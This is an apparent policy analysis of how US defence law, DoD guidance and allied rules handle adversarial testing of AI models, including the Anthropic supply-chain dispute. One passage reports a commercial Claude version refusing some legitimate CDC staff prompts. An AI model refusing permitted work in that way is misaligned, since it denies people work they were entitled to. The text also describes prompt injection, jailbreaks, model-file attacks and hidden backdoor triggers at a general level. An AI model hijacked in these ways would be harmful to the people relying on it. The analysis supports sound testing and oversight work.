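Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Kraus notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through this bill. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1512 comes closer to requiring adversarial tests than the NDAA's other AI provisions. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave DoD 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide policy on AI security into effect. The policy must address protection against threats such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and include testing standards to make AI systems resilient against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". DoD could hardly show such resilience without attacking its own systems. But the section doesn't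 specify who should attack them, with what access or how many times, so DoD might comply by replaying a public list of attacks. CAISI's experiments with tailored attacks showed that such a test can reveal little.

The section's list of threats also includes model serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model. The code can run when a computer loads the file, before the model answers any prompts. DoD has to inspect the file to find the code, because testing the model's behaviour would come too late.

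U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires DoD to write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, and then to change its procurement rules so that these contractors must follow the framework. The framework covers poisoned data, tampering, insider threats and theft, and its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told DoD to weigh this protection against any slowdown it causes in AI development. The section does not require anyone to test what a model does when it reads a hostile document, so a contractor could fully protect a model's weights and still deliver an agent that is easy to hijack.

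U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a common method for assessing AI models. A team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has until 1 June 2027 to write an assessment framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The level of assessment must depend on the risk of each use. DoD must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The team could make adversarial testing compulsory and set pass marks, but Congress did not require it to do either.

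Many systems will fall outside that compulsory assessment. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 DoD users a year, among other conditions. If 40 analysts use the port agent, DoD does not have to assess it under this section, even if a hijack could expose an intelligence source. A recognition model on a small fleet of drones might be exempt for the same reason. Counting users helps identify software that many people depend on, but it is a poor guide to which systems an enemy would most like to attack.

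The framework must also let DoD use other agencies' assessments, which might include CAISI's hijacking results. That would save work, but DoD would still need to test the tools and permissions it had added.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* covers the intelligence agencies. Their chief AI officer must set testing standards, in proportion to risk, for common uses such as machine translation and object detection. The section lists nine qualities to test, including performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness. Robustness and security are not on the list, although an official could read "safety" or "trustworthiness" to include them. Otherwise, an object detector could meet the standards on clean images alone. The section also extends the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to public models that they run on classified networks. It calls for secure computing environments for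 testing models before purchase. MYSTIC DEPOT, the shared test system that the agencies and DoD have asked companies to build, could run these pre-purchase tests.

| Section | Testing by attack | Pass mark | Deadlines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512, AI security policy | Implied by the standards for resilience to manipulation | None | Policy by 16 June; report to Congress by 31 August |
| 1513, rules for contractors | Not required | None | Progress report by 16 June |
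| 1533, common assessment framework | Left to the team | Left to the team | Team in place by 1 June |
| 6603, intelligence agencies | Left to the chief AI officer | Left to the chief AI officer | None |

It isn't clear whether DoD met its 2026 deadlines. The reports and briefings go to congressional committees, and these sections don't require DoD to publish them. Some indirect evidence comes from a DoD instruction on software that took effect on 8 September, which still relied on a 2025 guide for its AI security requirements, according to MeriTalk. If DoD had finished the section 1512 policy by then, the policy had apparently not replaced the guide.

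Congress had good reason not to write a pass mark into law. Under a 15% limit, for example, CAISI's test agent would have passed against the known attacks and failed against the tailored ones. A supplier could meet such a limit by choosing weak attacks, and developers would soon train their models against whichever test the law named. Congress could instead have required every test report to state the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the exact version tested, so that officials could compare reports without a fixed limit. Section 1533 requires documentation of how developers built a model, and the team could extend this requirement to the tests.

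The act also protects some of the red teams that carry out attacks for DoD. Under section 1507, the defence secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The provision covers cyber red teams in general, whose members may not know how to attack an AI model.

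### A ban that depends on origin

Section 1532 bars DoD from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or High Flyer, the fund behind it, however well a model performs in a test. Accounts differ on how much further the ban goes. The Congressional Research Service says it extends to systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus describes a narrower ban on models from DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, and says the defence secretary must also consider guidance restricting AI from other companies in adversary nations.

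Under the broader reading, DoD may not use models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 without a waiver, whereas under the narrower one, their status depends on what guidance the secretary issues.

Banning models by country of origin is a crude way to prevent hijacking, because robustness varies widely among both Chinese and American models. The ban makes more sense as protection against sabotage. Behavioural tests rarely find hidden triggers, so DoD can't rely on a good score to show that a foreign developer hasn't planted one. An agency still has to test the American models it buys instead, both for ordinary weaknesses and for poisoned data that their developers may have collected from the public web.

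The secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for some national-security work such as counterterrorism. DoD's testers can therefore ask to study a banned model, for example to learn how an enemy's system might respond to attack. Section 6604 separately requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

### How an authorisation uses test results

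The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to adapt the Department of Defense's authorisation process to AI. The department's chief information officer issued the second version in July 2025. Because the document is guidance, DoD organisations choose which of its recommendations suit their systems, but every system still needs an assessment and an authorisation.

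The team starts by considering what the system does and how much harm a failure could cause. For the port agent, it would consider the loss of secret files (confidentiality), a summary that leaves out two ships (integrity) and an agent that stops working when the analyst needs it (availability). The team then selects security controls from a standard catalogue. Tables in the guide match attacks on AI with controls that might reduce the risk. They draw heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks from the research organisation MITRE.

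The servers and software that host the model need an authorisation. The model itself goes through a separate, narrower assessment, and the team adds the results to the host system's authorisation package. The guide also tells teams to include the results of the model's testing and evaluation. If CAISI-style attacks diverted the port agent in 12 of 100 runs, the official could find that result in the package.

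The guide's strictest requirements concern scans of the surrounding software. When a scan produces a high or critical finding, the system's administrators have to keep strengthening the software, and the team then tests the model again in case the changes have affected it. If the administrators can't fix the problem before deployment, the official can either refuse authorisation or let the system run and justify the decision in a plan of action and milestones, which records known weaknesses and how the team will deal with them.

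A hijacking rate is hard to classify under this procedure. Software scanners report known flaws, which usually have a published severity rating, so an official can tell which ones require action. A hijacking rate of 12% has no such rating. One team might classify it as critical because the agent can send files outside the network, while another might record it as a limitation of the model, to which the rule about scan findings would not obviously apply. The guide does not settle the disagreement, because it sets no performance expectations for AI systems and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

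Under the guide, teams add a model's assessment to the authorisation package of any system that hosts the model, which avoids repeating a check of the same model file. But the result may not hold in a system with different tools, prompts or filters, so the official should ask whether the testers attacked the model alone or the complete agent.

After describing supply-chain threats, the Department of Defense adds in its guide that defences need to be tested against an opponent, in a representative contested environment or a suitable simulation, to ensure that they work. The guide does not specify which attacks to try. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but organisations should use it when they update those systems and in annual reviews of their security controls.

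DoD has since made the guide's security requirements compulsory for the AI services its teams use to develop proprietary software. Under the software instruction that took effect in September 2026, these services must be built to those requirements and explicitly authorised. MeriTalk reports that teams must also record the models and versions they use, and treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for security or safety. The reviewer could catch harmful code from a hijacked coding agent, even if nobody had noticed the attack.

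Officials will have less time for some of these decisions because Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 act introduces mandatory timelines for their work on cloud-hosted systems. A deadline can prevent an application from sitting unread for months, but it can also lead an official to accept a supplier's old test because a new one would take too long.

### Autonomous weapons

The most explicit requirement for adversarial testing, in DoD Directive 3000.09, is older than any of these provisions. The directive's 2023 version requires tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use practical countermeasures. An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing what the weapon does. For example, if a drone can recognise trucks under ordinary camouflage, the testers playing the enemy should be free to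 try something else.

The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They consider whether the weapon has met the directive's requirements, including those on testing. The directive does not set a common attack success rate, and one figure would make little sense for both a missile-defence system and a small attack drone. But it names the kind of opponent, which gives testers more direction than section 1512 does.

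The requirement was difficult to carry out. The head of the SABER programme acknowledged that, two years after DoD issued this version, the department's red teams had nowhere to combine different kinds of attack on AI. Testers could use camouflage and decoys on an ordinary range, but it would have been harder to simulate an enemy who broke into a sensor and put an adversarial patch on a truck in the same operation.

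The directive applies to weapons, so a language model that recommends targets to a human planner can fall outside it. The planner makes the final decision but may never see a ship or vehicle that a hijacked model left off the list. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed using the defence bill to close this gap. Its draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give DoD a year to revise the directive and related policies. The revised policies would also cover AI that supports or materially influences decisions about the use of force, such as target development.

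The draft calls for operational testing in line with the mission's risk, ways for operators to intervene and override a system, and procedures to field a system quickly after a change to its model or data. It does not repeat the 2023 requirement about adaptive adversaries. DoD could keep that language when it revises the directive, but the draft would not require it to.

### Contract clauses on political neutrality

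In October 2026, DoD issued standard contract language for procurement officials to use when applying the Trump administration's "unbiased AI" principles to purchases of language models. Under these principles, a model should put factual accuracy first, acknowledge uncertainty, and not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideological position.

A supplier has 15 business days to respond when DoD sends written notice of an output that appears to break the principles. MeriTalk reports that DoD intends the provisions to be material terms of the contract, which gives DoD grounds to act if the supplier does not correct a violation. Suppliers may have to provide documents about their models and a way for users to report bad outputs. The requirements also apply to subcontractors. DoD organisations may adapt the wording to the risk and complexity of a purchase, but they may not ignore the policy.

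These clauses do not set a pass mark either. "Ideological neutrality" is at least as hard to define as resistance to hijacking, yet DoD wrote contract terms for it without waiting for an agreed test. Uncertainty about measurement is therefore a weak reason for leaving robustness out of contracts. The White House budget office issued the memorandum behind the clauses on 11 December 2025, a week before Congress enacted section 1513, which also calls for contract rules but sets no date for them.

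However, DoD could not copy the neutrality clauses unchanged, because they depend heavily on users to notice a bad answer and complain. Users can often recognise a slanted answer, but a successful hijack may leave no sign. The port analyst would not complain about two ships that the summary never mentioned. A robustness clause would need to give DoD the right to test the system by attacking it, before purchase and after each major update. The clause would also need to provide a way to disconnect the agent at once, because fifteen business days is a long time if an adversary is already using an attack to take files.

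A supplier might also dispute who was responsible for a failure. Suppose planted text makes a model give a politically biased summary. DoD could treat the summary as a breach of the neutrality clause, while the supplier could argue that an attacker caused it or that DoD had removed a filter. Under a robustness clause, blaming the attacker would not be a defence, because the clause would be meant to prevent such failures. The parties would still need to agree which attacks the supplier had promised to resist and which parts of the system it controlled.

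### Voluntary testing before release

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to some powerful models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the process. National-security agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

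The benchmark measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations, but not how easily someone could hijack the model or get past its safeguards. A model with modest cyber skills could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous for the port analyst, whose agent needs only to read a web page and send an email to cause harm. It is also possible for a model that reaches the threshold to resist hijacking well. The result helps the government decide who should get early access to a powerful tool, but a defence buyer would need separate tests to decide whether to trust the model with its files.

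The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, errors in the benchmark could go unnoticed. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the standards independently, while the agencies keep the final decision. Secrecy has an advantage, since developers cannot train their models on a benchmark they have not seen. The proposal would preserve most of that advantage because staff at these centres can work with classified material. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

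### Britain, the EU and NATO

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's AI directive published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, whereas the American directive concerns weapons. JSP 936 puts the ministry's ethical principles into practice. One of those principles requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Under the directive, named senior officers are responsible for how their organisations use AI, and teams are expected to manage risks throughout a system's life.

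"Demonstrably" means that the project team must produce evidence, but the ministry has not set a common maximum attack success rate for meeting the principle. A British team testing the port agent would have to justify its own limit. This suits a ministry that buys many different systems, provided that someone outside the team checks the justification.

The European Defence Agency's 2025 paper on trustworthy AI is advisory. It collects standards, test tools and methods that national ministries can adopt, including the attack libraries described earlier. The agency can't order a member state to use them or to reject a system that fails the tests. The paper's main value is that countries that use the same tools can compare results more easily when they buy equipment together.

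NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for members to test the safety, security and robustness of AI within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. Members apply it through NATO or national certification procedures. The principle does not distinguish robustness to natural conditions, such as fog, from robustness to an enemy's attacks, so a member could focus on natural conditions and do little adversarial testing. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 aims for a testing network across the alliance, which could make members' methods more consistent.

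The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed European legal language on attacks against AI systems. It requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against threats including poisoned data and inputs designed to make a model fail, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A face-recognition system at a civilian border post may therefore have to meet a legal robustness requirement that does not apply to a similar system at a military base. If an army later passes its system to a civilian police force, the act can apply to the new use.

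The exclusion leaves military testing to national governments, which know more about the threats and can keep results secret. Extending the act's vague robustness requirement to defence would give ministries a legal duty, but they would still have to decide which attacks to test against.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

Two provisions in the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would affect robustness testing more directly than most of the 2026 act. One would speed up the deployment of new models, and the other would require people in DoD to report weaknesses. Some section numbers in the subcommittee's draft also appear in the 2026 act, so section 1512 of the draft is a different provision from the security policy in section 1512 of the act.

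The rapid-deployment provision aims to make new AI systems available on DoD's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The House Armed Services Committee draft lists adversarial testing among the security checks that DoD must be able to perform. It also calls for a register of each system's versions and security status, which would help officials see whether an earlier test still applies.

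Thirty days is enough to run a large automated test. Testers needed up to about 12,000 runs to support the claim in the earlier audit example. If each run takes five minutes, that would take one machine about 42 days, but ten machines could finish in just over four. People would need much of the remaining time to write attacks for the new model, check the judge's decisions and test any fixes. A team with only a few days for this work might reuse attacks that worked on the previous model.

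The draft would require DoD to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise and deploy each system, and to report to Congress every year on progress towards the 30-day goal. It would not require DoD to report how many systems were hijacked in testing or how many failed. Managers would have a public reason to shorten the test but no comparable reason to make it harder. Congress could correct this by asking for both sets of figures.

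The reporting provision would create one programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DoD. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness that could lead to unauthorised behaviour, so a red team that found a way to hijack the port agent would probably have to report it even if no enemy had used it. An incident would include harm, operation outside approved limits, and some near misses. Unlike the definition of "control incident" in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, this definition of an incident does not depend on whether an attacker caused the event. If an agent mailed out a folder, staff could therefore report it first and investigate the cause afterwards.

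An official would then decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the most serious group, DoD would need a written plan and would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before the system continued in operational use. People who reported problems in good faith would be protected from retaliation. A central programme could be especially useful for hijacking because attacks that succeed on one model often work on others. If one office found that planted text could divert its agent, others could try the same attack on theirs before an adversary did.

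Neither provision was law at the start of December 2026. Both were in the bill that the House committee approved on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the reporting programme in that bill but does not mention the rapid-deployment framework. The article covers only some of the technology provisions, so the omission is weak evidence that the House had dropped the framework.

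The Senate committee's version has different priorities. It would standardise the security authorisation process across the military services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. It also calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. Common rules could make it easier for one service to use another's test evidence, and would give DoD a convenient place to require details of the attacks.

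Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill in July because they objected to the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Negotiators later began work on a joint House and Senate version (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were also trying to add export controls on AI chips. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, the new Congress will have to reintroduce it and may change or omit both provisions.

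## Have robustness results changed what gets deployed?

In the decisions that DoD and the courts have documented publicly, officials gave speed, security clearances, contract terms and trust in the supplier as their reasons for choosing AI models. None is on record citing an attack success rate. DoD tests models before using them, so robustness results may have influenced some choices in private, but outsiders can't confirm this.

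### The January 2026 strategy

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told DoD to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. According to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, the strategy left how to meet the 30-day target to later guidance.

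The strategy changed the terms on which DoD buys AI. Officials must put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). DoD had used "Responsible AI" to mean its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO reports that under the strategy the term means using models whose suppliers place no limits on lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. GAO's summary mentions no similar criterion for resistance to attack.

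DoD's clearest adversarial-testing rule requires autonomous weapons to be tested against adaptive adversaries. The board may be able to waive this rule because it is in a DoD directive, not a statute. The board can't waive the AI security policy that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act, but Congress let DoD decide how demanding the policy's tests should be. DoD does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has ever waived an adversarial test.

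A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, which includes making sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum gave no office responsibility for this work and directed no money to it, while requiring DoD to deploy new models within a month. The memorandum also called for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, which could lead to better tests if Congress pays for them.

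### Who is left to do the testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of US military systems in realistic conditions, independently of the people who develop and buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half within seven days. War on the Rocks reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. It isn't clear how many of the dropped programmes used AI. The military services also run their own tests, so the dropped programmes lost independent oversight but may still be tested.

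The other obvious candidate is the responsible-AI office under the CDAO, DoD's chief AI officer. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). War on the Rocks reported that the office began work on clearer testing processes that spring, but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

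GAO reviewed responsible AI in DoD in October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, or 126 for each filled post in the responsible AI office. The office does not have to assess them all itself, because it mainly writes guidance for the military services and defence agencies to carry out. But GAO found that a shortage of staff and poor collaboration were holding the work back. It recommended that the CDAO address the shortage and settle roles and how often members meet in the forum where DoD organisations discuss responsible AI. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. One of these, for a timeline for defining DoD's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025.

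In August 2025 the CDAO also stopped reporting to the deputy defence secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The officer is responsible both for spreading AI through the department and for overseeing its responsible use, and would have to weigh one duty against the other if a test result threatened a deployment deadline. An outside test office could check that decision, which makes the cuts there more important.

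### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025, DoD launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. It is meant for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that DoD added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Officials said that both had cleared Impact Level 5, that DoD was moving at "wartime speed", and that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on one.

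Impact Level 5 is a security level for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Assessors check the environment the model runs in, so a model that is easy to hijack could still run in an approved one. Claude received clearance at this level in June 2025, but DoD still left it off the platform because of a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

Officials could have consulted some public evidence about these suppliers' models. Gray Swan had found GPT-5.6 Sol much easier to hijack than Claude Opus 5. GAO's investigators had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the spring, although GAO did not publish the results until November. These tests covered public products, so the results might not apply to DoD's own versions, which have different settings. To find out, DoD would have needed to repeat the attacks on those versions, and it has not said whether it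 did.

Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July 2026. A user might give an agent its own instructions and documents, and either can change how easily an attacker can hijack it. At one hour per agent, 50 testers would need about a year to test them all. DoD would have to limit what all the agents can do, then run test attacks on every agent with access to sensitive files and on a sample of the others.

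On 1 May 2026, DoD increased the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. War on the Rocks links the decision to the dispute with Anthropic and says that DoD did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. DoD has published no robustness results for any of the eight.

Edwards names Nvidia among the companies whose products run at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified work. In December, one of Nvidia's models came last in Gray Swan's hijacking comparison. Officials could not have known this in May, and DoD may be using a different Nvidia product. Officials now have good reason to run the same kind of test on whichever product DoD uses.

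### The designation of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, DoD told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that DoD would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws on 3 March.

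Michael, who had also led the negotiations, set out DoD's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, and that DoD would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in law, sought a role in approving operations and become hostile in the press. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had wanted DoD to call them in real time for an exception to the limits.

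Lawfare describes another government concern, that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. It said that its limits on DoD's use were contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. Once a model was running on DoD's systems, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. DoD and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it. They gave it prompts that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with earlier baselines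 and with human responses.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court found very little in the government's record to support the memo's concerns, although Michael's remark about manipulation sounds like a finding about robustness. She also found no discussion of DoD's own tests, or of why they would fail to detect hidden biases. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" when he met the company's leaders on 24 February, and did not describe the model as unsafe or insecure.

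At a July hearing, government lawyers argued that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for DoD to evaluate like hardware (Texas Public Radio, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The TrojAI results partly support this argument, because testers rarely find a hidden trigger through behaviour alone. But this limitation also applies to the models that replaced Claude, so it is a reason for caution about all AI suppliers, not for excluding one.

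If anything, the public robustness evidence pointed the other way. In the hijacking contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants had the least success against a Claude model and the most against a Gemini one. But DoD was using separate Claude models built for national-security work, and their robustness results are not public. The government's main concern was whether it could trust the developer, and a model's resistance to outside attackers does not show that.

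During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that the company's training and testing of Claude had convinced it that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. His claim was about reliability in general, not about attacks.

The two designations led to two court cases with opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
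|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What the law treats as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The court set aside the first designation | DoD can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in DoD work |

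The Washington judges held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them finding "ample support" for DoD's actions. They accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but said its motive did not matter. Neither court based its decision on how easily an outsider could attack Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

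The Washington ruling could affect robustness indirectly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and a supplier worried about being targeted might train its defence models to refuse less, which would also remove some of their protection against hijacking.

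If DoD feared that Claude would refuse authorised military tasks, it could have given the model several hundred such tasks and counted the refusals. The government's lawyers cited one real case from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. A refusal test would not rule out a hidden restriction that appears only in rare circumstances, but it would have given DoD a refusal rate to compare with those of other suppliers' models.

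Evidence of capability seems to have changed decisions more quickly. In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model and the model's ability to find software flaws. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it soon afterwards. In June, Michael called models such as Mythos "cyber weapons" and said that companies had a responsibility to be careful with them (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

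### The DeepSeek ban

Congress barred DoD from using DeepSeek's models in December 2025, less than three months after CAISI published results showing that the models were much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones. Those results may have persuaded some lawmakers, but Congress defined the ban by company, so DeepSeek cannot escape it by passing a test. Waivers depend on what DoD wants a model for, not on how the model performs.

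The ban is based on who made the model. Congress could instead have acted on the test results by setting a standard for every supplier, and some American open-weight models might have failed it too.

### Speed or testing first

Supporters of faster deployment argue that delay harms the military by keeping useful software out of operations. Cameron Stanley, the CDAO, says an authorisation to operate can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign in 2026. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

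The number of targets does not show whether they were correct. In the latest public results, from 2024, Maven identified objects with 60% accuracy and human analysts with 84%. Maven may have improved since then. People can catch some of its mistakes, but intelligence officials want to use it to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give a single officer checking them all 3.6 seconds for each.

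Delaying updates can also leave a system less robust. Newer models often resist known attacks better than older ones, as Gemini 3 Pro did when researchers replayed the contest's attacks. An agency that takes 18 months to approve an update keeps the old model's weaknesses in the meantime.

However, adversarial testing probably accounts for little of the delay. A typical authorisation takes 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks, while even a large set of attacks needs only days of computing and perhaps a few weeks of human work. Waiving the tests would therefore save little time unless DoD first shortened the rest of the process. DoD is trying out AI agents that would write some of the compliance documents. This could save time without removing any tests, provided someone checks whether text planted in a supplier's paperwork can mislead the agents.

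Another argument for deploying quickly is that users will find faults that testers miss. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found the refusals because they could see that the model had not answered. Users are much less likely to find hijacking, because a successful attack may leave nothing for them to notice.

War on the Rocks argues for testing models before deployment because, if nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it. Test pilots did this when they overrode DARPA's air-combat AI too early. But well over a million people used GenAI.mil without any published robustness results, which suggests that the lack of such results doesn't stop people from using a model. Most of GenAI.mil's announced uses are office tasks, though, and people may be more willing to experiment with AI when filling in a travel form than when drawing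 up a target list.

War on the Rocks also warns that fluent, precise recommendations can make people trust a model too much. For hijacking, too much trust is more dangerous than too little, because an analyst who distrusts an agent will reread the documents and may find the missing ships. The better argument for testing first is therefore that some failures are invisible to users and impossible to reverse, such as the loss of a secret file or a strike on the wrong building.

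This suggests that DoD could treat systems differently depending on what harm a failure would cause. It could reasonably field a memo-drafting chatbot quickly and fix faults as users report them, as long as the chatbot has no access to sensitive files and can't send anything out. An agent that reads documents from the open web and can reach secret files, or a system that recommends targets, should face tailored attacks before deployment. But if DoD requires these tests without hiring enough people to run them, applications will wait in a queue, and supporters of faster deployment will be right to complain.

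### What remains classified or unpublished

DoD has not released the results of its tests on Claude or on the models that replaced it. The court papers show that DoD and its contractors tested each new Claude model's security and behaviour before use, but it isn't clear whether anyone attacked the models with jailbreaks or planted text, or whether a model ever failed. There are no public figures for Maven's accuracy since 2024.

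DoD missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects and has said nothing about their status, according to War on the Rocks. One of those projects, Agent Network, is meant to speed up battle management and targeting, so an enemy would have a strong motive to attack it.

Some safety work outside DoD is also secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration and AI companies were developing secret safety measures. DoD has good reason to classify working attacks and detailed weaknesses, since an enemy could use them. It could still publish how many models it attacked before deployment, how much access and how many attempts the testers had, and how often the results delayed or stopped a deployment.
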